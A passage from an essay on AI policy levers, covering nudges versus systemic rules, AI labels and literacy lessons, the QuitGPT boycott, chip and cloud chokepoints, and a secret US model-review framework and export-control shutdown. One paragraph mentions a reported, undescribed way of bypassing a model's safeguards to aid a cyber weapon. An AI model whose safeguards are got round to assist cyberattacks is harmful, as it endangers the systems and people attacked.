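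Rust also saved Google time. Programmers had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and code reviews took about 25 percent less time. An AI safeguard that blocks harmless requests or delays a launch costs the company money, so companies will probably be less willing to adopt it voluntarily.

### Someone has to want the safer tool

A critic could object that the contrast between attitudes and infrastructure is false. Google has safe database tools because some of its engineers cared enough to build them. Attitudes also affect whether a firm supports an infrastructure measure or works around it, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips after the first export controls.

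The objection is right that policy levers come from people who care about safety. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. These employees already cared about safety, and they asked for government action because they didn't think caring was enough.

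However, measures such as safer default settings reduce the number of people who have to care about safety. A small team at Google maintains the safer web tools for many thousands of developers, including those who rarely think about security. Trainers would have to persuade each of those developers and everyone the company hires later. Ethics training therefore seems most valuable for the few people who choose the tools or control what a company releases.

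Technical controls can also enforce a norm. Warden's proposed veto would at first depend on whether colleagues respected it. If a company's systems blocked any product release without the owner's approval, the veto would also bind colleagues who disagreed, and the owner would have the authority that the ethics staff lacked. But an owner who didn't care, or whose bonus depended on the launch date, could still approve an unsafe product.

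## Measures aimed at users' choices

Ethics training is meant to change what developers build, while labels, lessons, warnings and boycotts target what people do with the products. Social scientists have argued for years about how much such measures can achieve, mostly in climate policy, and much of that argument applies to AI.

### Shove against attitude, behaviour and choice

In *Beyond the ABC* (2010), the sociologist Elizabeth Shove criticised a model of social change that she saw behind climate policy in Britain and elsewhere. ABC stands for attitude, behaviour and choice. In this model, information changes people's attitudes, attitudes change their behaviour, and emissions fall because millions of people make better choices.

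Shove argued that the model leaves out the arrangements that make some conduct normal. Watson (2016), in *Social Practice, Climate Change and the Energy Transition*, gives one of Shove's examples, in which people in a car-dependent society may care about pollution and still drive because they need to get around.

Shove (2014), in *Putting practice into policy*, suggests that governments stop trying to persuade individuals and instead look at how practices such as commuting or showering every day take hold. A practice combines materials, skills and meanings. Daily showering, for example, depends on hot running water and on the idea that a shower is refreshing.

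Similar circumstances sustain AI use. A student who gets a chatbot to write her essays may know that she learns less that way, but she does it because the essay counts towards her grade, she works on it at home, and her classmates are doing the same. A supervised exam would change this practice without having to change her attitude, which is what a course on responsible use would try to do.

In *Climate change or social change?* (2011), Whitmarsh, O'Neill and Lorenzoni replied that the two approaches can be combined. Shove answered in *On the difference between chalk and cheese* (2011) that theories of behaviour treat people as independent agents who choose what to do, while theories of practice treat them as carriers of activities that outlast any one person.

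Shove's best example combines infrastructure-level measures with persuasion, even though the theories behind them may not be compatible. In 2005 the Japanese government stopped heating or cooling its buildings between 20°C and 28°C. It also encouraged men to take off their jackets and ties in summer, the prime minister appeared in short sleeves, and department stores promoted suitable clothes. Shove cites an estimate that the summer campaign saved 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That total doesn't show how much the thermostat rule and the persuasion each contributed, but leaving offices at 28°C would probably have been very unpopular if people had still been required to wear ties.

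### Chater and Loewenstein's change of mind

Chater and Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who had spent about 20 years designing measures for individuals, later made a similar criticism. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, they say that some of their efforts to help people lose weight or save more failed, and that others worked but had tiny effects compared with the problem. They distinguish the "i-frame", attempts to change how people act under existing rules, from the "s-frame", changes to the rules themselves. They want their field to concentrate on changing the rules.

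Their evidence for modest effects includes the small average gain in the nudge-unit trials described earlier. They also cite Saccardo and colleagues, who analysed two vaccination trials with 187,134 people, along with 111 other trials. Nudges looked more effective when researchers measured a narrow outcome over a short period. Similarly, an AI warning could reduce mistakes on the next question without improving anyone's work a year later.

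Chater and Loewenstein's more controversial claim is that individual measures draw support away from systemic ones. They point out that companies opposed to regulation often promote individual solutions, as fossil fuel companies did with the personal carbon footprint. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned about a nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when participants also learned how little the nudge would achieve, so the loss of support may come from overselling the nudge. Chater and Loewenstein also cite Werfel's field study in Japan, in which households randomly assigned to report what they had done to save energy became less supportive of a carbon tax.

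The best-known critics are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote the book *Nudge*. Sunstein says he never saw individual measures displace systemic ones during his time in government, and he dismisses the survey evidence as unreliable. Zhao and Chen cite a pooled analysis that found no systematic tendency for one environmentally friendly behaviour to reduce others, but whether a nudge weakens support for a tax is a slightly different question. Many commentators say governments need both kinds of measure, which Chater and Loewenstein accept.

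The experiments make displacement plausible, but they don't show how often it changes what a legislature does. No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could tell half of a sample about a school course on spotting deepfakes, then ask everyone whether they support a law against tools for making deepfakes.

Another commentator, Hallsworth, argues that the distinction between the two frames does not hold up well. Defaults, for example, are hard to classify. Chater and Loewenstein treat automatic pension enrolment as an individual measure because employees can leave, but they also say that the category depends on whose choices are being considered. A ban on cigarette displays is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy cigarettes, and a binding rule for shopkeepers. By the same reasoning, a law requiring chatbots to leave training off by default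 would be a nudge for users and a rule for companies, though it would be an infrastructure-level lever under either classification.

### What labels change

The legal duties to mark AI-made content, covered earlier, will matter to readers only if labels affect what they think or do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same text without the label. People thought the labelled text was less accurate, but the label had limited effects beyond that. Some earlier experiments also found lower ratings for labelled content, while others found no significant difference.

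Labels also reduce trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were presented as AI-generated.

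People respond to AI labels by judging content on its origin, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. A label makes an accurate AI-written summary of a bus timetable less credible, as it does an invented quotation. Suppose 100 AI-made pictures are circulating. 80 are harmless and labelled, and 20 are deceptive because someone has removed their labels. Every label then makes people doubt a harmless picture, and the missing labels may make the other 20 look more authentic.

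Lower trust also may not reduce sharing by the same amount. People share pictures because they are funny or because they embarrass a political opponent, and they can do so without believing what the pictures show.

### Lessons and warnings

AI-literacy courses teach people how AI systems work and where they fail. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants then scored 55.22 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.44 in a control group. But they rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion at 5.53, compared with 5.42 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These self-ratings are weak evidence of whether the lesson improved that ability, because people can misjudge how easily they are persuaded.

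Knowing more about AI may also encourage people to use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) surveyed roughly 380 students. Those who relied more on chatbots tended to see more benefit to the originality of their writing, and this link was stronger among students with higher AI literacy. The difference was small, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation, and a survey can't show what caused it. Still, a literacy course meant to reduce chatbot use could instead increase it.

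*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends courses that correct particular misconceptions, such as the belief that a chatbot's explanation reliably shows how it reached its answer. Such courses seem more promising than a general introduction. But Chater and Loewenstein cite commentators who argue that education aimed at a specific behaviour almost never changes it.

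Warnings are meant to reduce over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. Giving sources also helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. Most of this research used multiple-choice questions, so the findings may not apply to drafting a report.

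Unlike a warning on one doubtful answer, a permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the notice appears beside all 100. Users have as much reason to ignore it as programmers have to approve an agent's requests without reading them.

More information can also make matters worse. In a tutoring experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that adding the AI's written reasoning to its suggestions increased over-reliance. Even without the reasoning, two groups who saw the AI's suggestions were wrong on 66 percent and 76 percent of the questions the AI got wrong. People who saw no suggestions did significantly better on those questions. An app could apply this finding by asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, instead of relying on the user to be careful.

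### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company so far is QuitGPT, which American activists launched in late January 2026. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reported just over 17,000 sign-ups by mid-February.

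On February 27 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems. Anthropic had just fallen out with the Pentagon after insisting that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Singh (2026) reports in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent the day after OpenAI's agreement. Claude reached number one in Apple's US app store.

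The 295 percent increase in deletions is smaller than it sounds, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in 1,000 normally does so, the increase brings the figure to about four in 1,000. The organisers claimed more than 2.5 million participants, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), but that count includes people who had only pledged to leave or shared a post. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. By June the app had a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

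Claude may have made a more lasting gain. In three surveys of American adults in March and April, Epoch AI found that 3.0, then 4.4, then 4.3 percent had used Claude in the past week. All three came after the Pentagon deal, so they can't show how many people used Claude before it.

ChatGPT was already losing market share before the boycott. Its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* Ordinary competition probably explains much of this. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the major AI services keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year. Customers switch more often around major model releases. Only 2.9 percent of consumers pay for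 any of these services, so few people have a subscription to cancel in a boycott.

Leaving a chatbot is easy, which helps a boycott recruit people but may also make the boycott less costly to the company. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey whose respondents were unusually interested in technology, 82.4 percent of 170 active users had more than one chatbot. These users can drop one in protest and return to it a month later.

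The campaign had a clearer effect on what OpenAI said about its contract. Within days, Sam Altman admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to clarify the terms. He said the company wanted to make clear that its AI should not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI sought to revise the agreement rather than abandon it. The timing suggests that public anger mattered, though the effect of cancelled subscriptions cannot be separated from that of bad publicity.

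### Why the better-tested measure can look weaker

Most of the trials described here concern measures for individuals, because researchers can show a label to a random half of their participants but can't apply an export control to a random half of the world's chip buyers. In defending nudges, Thaler used the term "permission bias" for this kind of limit, where researchers can test only what someone will let them try.

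A trial removes many of the errors that can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a warning and a rule for cloud companies each prevent 5 percent of some harm. A trial of the warning finds an effect of about 5 percent. The cloud rule takes effect everywhere at once, in a year when the harm would have fallen by 20 percent anyway. The total fall is 24 percent, and an analyst who simply compares the harm before and after would attribute all of it to the rule. The rule would then look almost five times as effective as the warning, although the two are equally effective.

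Trials can also underestimate measures aimed at individuals. A trial of a literacy course with 200 pupils can't show what would happen if every pupil took it and copying from a chatbot became embarrassing. Results are also hard to compare across types of measure, because label experiments measure belief while studies of chip controls count chips, and there is no common unit for the two.

Chater and Loewenstein argue that demanding randomised trials would rule out most important reforms, and that comparisons between countries and over time are imperfect but very informative. They are right that democracies extended the vote without running a trial first. But this argument can let advocates hold the measures they prefer to a lower standard. Estimates from weaker studies should at least have wider ranges of uncertainty.

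Simulations are one substitute. *S-Frame Vs. I-Frame Interventions* (Veltri, 2026) modelled how a behaviour spreads through a population. Systemic measures achieved much more than individual ones when their designers understood the social network correctly, but lost much of that advantage when they targeted the wrong people or when people returned to old habits. Individual measures brought smaller, steadier gains. The systemic measure relied on people influencing one another, which is quite unlike refusing to sell a chip, so the results provide little evidence about export controls.

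### Designs that could help

When countries introduce the same measure at different times, the later adopters can serve as a comparison group. Suppose Spain requires chatbots to restrict children's accounts by default, and Portugal does the same a year later. During that year, harmful chats per 100,000 children fall from 100 to 70 in Spain and from 90 to 80 in Portugal. Subtracting Portugal's fall of 10 from Spain's 30 gives an estimated effect of 20 fewer harmful chats per 100,000 children. Researchers can then check whether harmful chats drop similarly in Portugal when its rule begins.

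This comparison works only if the two countries would have followed similar trends without the rule. Spain may have acted because it had an unusually bad year, in which case the number might have fallen anyway. The chatbot company might also change its product in both countries at once, which would hide part of the effect. If Spanish teenagers used Portuguese accounts to avoid the rule, Portugal's figures would get worse and the rule would look more effective than it was.

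A company's own launch dates can provide similar evidence. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examined whether ChatGPT replaces ordinary web searches. Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so early users may differ from later ones. The study therefore also used a date households did not choose, when OpenAI expanded access to ChatGPT's search feature. Ordinary searches fell among households that had previously searched less, but the study found no detectable change overall.

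Some systemic measures can be randomised. An AI company could assign different defaults to different accounts, and a large employer could install a filtering gateway in half of its offices. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips could also be tested, because it has a sharp threshold. If many data centres start renting out just under 12 million TPP to restricted customers, that would be good evidence that the rule changes their behaviour, though not that it improves safety.

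### The case for choice

A measure that works poorly on average may still be worth having if it leaves people free to decide. Several of Chater and Loewenstein's commentators are uneasy about regulating behavior that mainly affects the person doing it. Johnson and Dana add that a bad nudge wastes resources, while a bad regulation can harm everyone.

People need different things from the same product. A dyslexic student may use a chatbot to correct spelling that would otherwise hide what she knows, while her classmate uses it to avoid reading the book. A block on the school network stops both of them. A teacher who discusses chatbot use with each student can decide differently for each, although this takes far more time.

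Legitimacy is another reason to prefer choice. Shove reports that some critics of nudging worry that governments could edit people's choices without public debate. Her own approach is open to the same objection. One of her examples is Tapiola, a Finnish town whose planners tried to encourage harmonious family life through everything from kitchen layouts to the distance between home and school. Residents who wanted a different family life would have had to work around the buildings.

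Chater and Loewenstein reply that companies already design the conditions in which people choose, often to their customers' disadvantage. They want democratic debate to set the balance between protection and freedom. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks users choose freely as long as an app is left unregulated. It is less reassuring where a government has its own interest in how a company's AI is used.

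Users' choices influence companies most on matters that users can observe. Egan and colleagues found that customers are very sensitive to price and regard AI services as increasingly close substitutes, so the threat of losing them should keep prices down. Customers can't easily check how long a company keeps their conversations, but they can act on a news report. In the Pentagon case, few regulators were likely to act for them, because the US government was the other party to the contract.

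## Who controls the levers and who can correct them

Whoever controls an effective lever has power over everyone who depends on it, at home or abroad. The US government decides who may buy Nvidia's chips and who may rent them abroad. In June 2026, a single letter from the government led to the worldwide shutdown of two hosted models.

### How network hubs give states power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this kind of power comes from. Businesses build networks to move money, goods and data cheaply, and newcomers tend to connect to whichever point already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. One example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single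 New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks wanted faster and safer messages, but the system they built also allowed governments to monitor and block payments.

A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that can give orders to whoever runs the hub. In 2019 the United States could get vast amounts of data from its internet companies, but it had no institution that could make them cut other countries off.

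Both effects apply to AI.

| Hub | What its controller can learn | Whom it can exclude | Nearest alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Who buys them, and where they are if tracking works | Buyers in restricted countries | Huawei's chips, smuggled chips |
| Clouds | Who rents how much, and roughly what kind of work they do | Restricted customers above a set amount of compute | Other providers, a country's own data centres |
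| Hosted models | What users ask, if the provider keeps logs | Any account, within hours | Open-weight models |

With its June letter, the Commerce Department made companies that host models do what Farrell and Newman had thought the government could not make internet companies do. American control over chips is less complete, because TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. When hubs are spread over several countries, those countries have to cooperate to use them as chokepoints.

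### Building alternatives

Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose. A state that fears exclusion can isolate itself, build a replacement or find a chokepoint of its own. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. China has also used its position in rare earths, metals that many electronics need, as leverage. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 post in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, described Washington easing its threats to keep those metals coming.

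Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger to the United States was its allies leaving, because those allies control other hubs or could credibly build them. The June shutdown gave allies a reason to consider leaving. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that "tech sovereignty" was a prominent issue at that month's G7 summit.

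Several of the public computing programmes described earlier, including those in the EU, Britain and India, also give governments somewhere to run a model that no foreign company can switch off. They began before the June order, and none of them could replace Claude for a whole country. Britain and India still rely mainly on American chips, so an export rule could affect their next order of chips even if a letter to Anthropic did not affect them.

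Independence also costs money. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that local AI can cost 10 to 30 percent more. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on American AI, and a sudden shutdown would cost it $2 million. A local service would cost an extra $100,000 to $300,000 a year, so it is worth buying once the yearly chance of a shutdown exceeds 5 percent at the low end of that range, or 15 percent at the high end. Before June 2026, most companies would probably have put that chance near zero. These thresholds apply only if the local service is just as good, which is often untrue.

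Each use of a lever can weaken it in this way. Customers who leave pay for the development of alternatives, and the next order affects fewer people. Some of this may already be happening. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In 2026, according to the essay, they made up about 61 percent of usage among the top models there. It is hard to attribute most of that rise to fear of a shutdown, because these models are also much cheaper and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most. The lever over hosted models seems likely to weaken within months or a few years, while the one over chips should last longer because Huawei is far behind.

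### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

The American system of 2026 is a good test of whether anyone can correct whoever holds these levers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, which applies Farrell and Newman's idea to the order, points out that the order never defines a trusted partner. The order also doesn't say how long the partners' early access lasts or when everyone else gets the model.

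Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August and kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, identifying the partners cleared for early access to a model.

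The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. These are plausible reasons for withholding test questions and customers' names, but it is harder to believe that no part of a seven-page framework could safely be made public.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In June, officials also told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported.

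### Does it amount to licensing?

The order says it doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created one anyway. The Center cites the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days after the order and OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. In its view, no single step creates a licensing system, but together they do, because every developer now knows what may happen to a company that refuses.

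Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise."

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a more favourable reading. It assumes the ban on licensing means what it says, but values the government benchmark because it could measure when a model has become dangerous and any later mandatory system would need it. Sam Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive."

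A developer that skips the review breaks no law, so this isn't licensing in the strict sense. The best evidence against the critics would be a company that skipped it, released a comparable model and faced no consequences. Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened, because nobody has to disclose who took part. In June, though, when the public could use a model from Anthropic or OpenAI depended on government permission, and the two companies had fewer protections than an ordinary licence applicant. An applicant for an alcohol licence, for example, can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal.

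### The legal basis and the security case

The government did not publish the legal basis for its June directive at the time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on the export regulations that BIS administers. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. How well this power fits an AI model depends on what the government thinks Anthropic was exporting:

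- **The weights** fit best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers** might count, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking all foreigners only if the model's filters were inadequate.
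- **Any use of the model** is the hardest to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over a network, and BIS faces the same doubt over rented chips.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials used export controls only as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious.

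If Sacks was right about the danger, officials had good reason to act quickly. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The critics' objections to the procedure are valid regardless of who was right about the flaw. Cato argues that the industry had no reason to expect export controls, and that the government relied on verbal evidence without a report from an expert evaluation. Anthropic could argue with officials in private, but nobody had told it what standard the model had to meet.

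The letter's lack of detail also makes it hard to rule out a bad motive. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the order by celebrating his department's earlier break with Anthropic. A secret list of partners could also hide a bad motive. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other party. It doesn't allege that this has happened, but under the present rules the public might never find out if it did.

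De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review dangerous models before release but objects to how the US government does it. For decades, the government has published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own testing methods classified. Data centre operators can work out whether they are over the threshold in the November rule on remote access, but AI developers can't look up the level of hacking ability that makes a model "covered".

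### Suppliers that limit a government's use

Companies can hold power over governments too. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its contract. Chatham House says no American company had received that label before.

Courts have disagreed about the supply chain risk designations of Anthropic. By June a federal judge had concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2-1 to uphold a parallel designation, which can be lawful even if the other is not because it was made under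 a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any hosted model, since the provider can always change it or turn it off. An allied government could raise the same concern about every American model, and could also worry that the US government might order the change.

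Anthropic's limits did little to restrict the Pentagon, because OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement for classified work. A supplier's refusal limits a government only if comparable suppliers also refuse, and a June 5 directive penalizes refusal by telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Even so, Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, so the government evidently still wanted the model.

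Many people will be glad that a company tried to prevent mass surveillance. But Anthropic's executives answer to no voters, and another company might use the same power to protect its business or a politician it likes. Congress could write the limits into law, which would bind every supplier and give the public a way to change them.

### Restricting access or preparing for harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely much less on controlling access to AI. They compare restrictions on powerful AI to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect the restrictions to fail as training gets cheaper and more people can do it, and say that enforcing them would take ever more intrusive controls. They add that restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, so one flaw or bad decision can affect everyone.

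"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A model that helps write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The recipient's email provider can see where the message came from and how many other people got it, and can block it regardless of which model wrote it. Resilience also includes fixing software flaws faster and reporting incidents, and it gives governments no single point of control to misuse.

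The argument is persuasive for most cybercrime. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and companies can restore files from backups. It also fits the evidence that open-weight models trail hosted ones in hacking ability by only about half a year, so defenders will soon have to cope with those abilities whatever happens to Fable or Mythos.

People who favour restrictions reply that society can't absorb every kind of harm. An engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine, and the harm couldn't be reversed. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee quoted by CBS News, said that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. If that is possible, a policy of learning from incidents could fail at the first serious incident.

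The disagreement is partly about how likely such disasters are, and partly about whether restrictions would prevent them or only delay them. A delay still helps if people use the time to prepare. Six months could be long enough to replace a hospital's vulnerable software, but probably not to build vaccine factories. Resilience seems the better main strategy where damage is recoverable and the ability to cause it is about to spread anyway. The case for restricting access is much stronger for biological weapons, even though restrictions will be imperfect.

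### Safeguards for whoever holds the lever

Governments and companies will keep using these levers, so the rules they follow matter. Each case so far points to a safeguard that would have helped, and most of these safeguards already exist somewhere.

| Safeguard | What went wrong without it | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Developers can't look up which models the US framework covers | The 12 million TPP threshold in the November rule |
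| Narrow orders | An order against foreigners also cut off Americans | The EU's WhatsApp order, which covers access to one interface |
| Notice | Anthropic had to comply at once, and Civitai had days | The EU's Android decision, which gave Google at least a year for most changes |
| Appeal | Civitai's users had no obvious way to challenge a payment firm | British orders against a platform's suppliers, which need a court's approval first |
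| Expiry date | The US order sets no end to trusted partners' early access | The WhatsApp order, which can last three years at most |
| Outcome reporting | The public can't see what US reviews found | CAISI's public assessments, until officials stopped them |

The WhatsApp order has more of these safeguards than any other measure in the table. It is narrow and temporary, Meta can appeal it, and the Commission has released the full text. But it came about eight months after Meta banned rival assistants, a delay that would be far too long if a model were helping people attack hospitals.

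A law could let the government block a model immediately but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under such a law, the June 12 order would have expired on June 26, and officials would have needed a judge's approval to keep the controls until June 30, when they lifted them. The judge could have examined classified evidence in private. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power of roughly this kind, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

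The government could publish part of its review policy and keep the rest secret. In August five Democratic senators called for a framework set by Congress and asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The public document could state which abilities trigger a review, how long reviews take and how many models the government has delayed, and the test questions could go in the annex.

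Outcome reporting is the least developed of the six safeguards. Suppliers that want one of the November rule's exemptions have to report monthly, but to BIS rather than to the public. A public report on each lever could give the number of refusals, the number that officials later reversed, and the best available estimate of how much targeted use continued by other routes. Without such figures, a legislature deciding whether to renew a power will hear mostly from the agency that wants to keep it.

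Most of these safeguards would protect American companies better than foreign users. A hospital in Lyon that lost access to Fable 5 in June would probably have had no part in a hearing between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. The law could require the judge to consider users abroad, or officials to warn allied governments before an order takes effect. Allies might then see less reason to build their own replacements.
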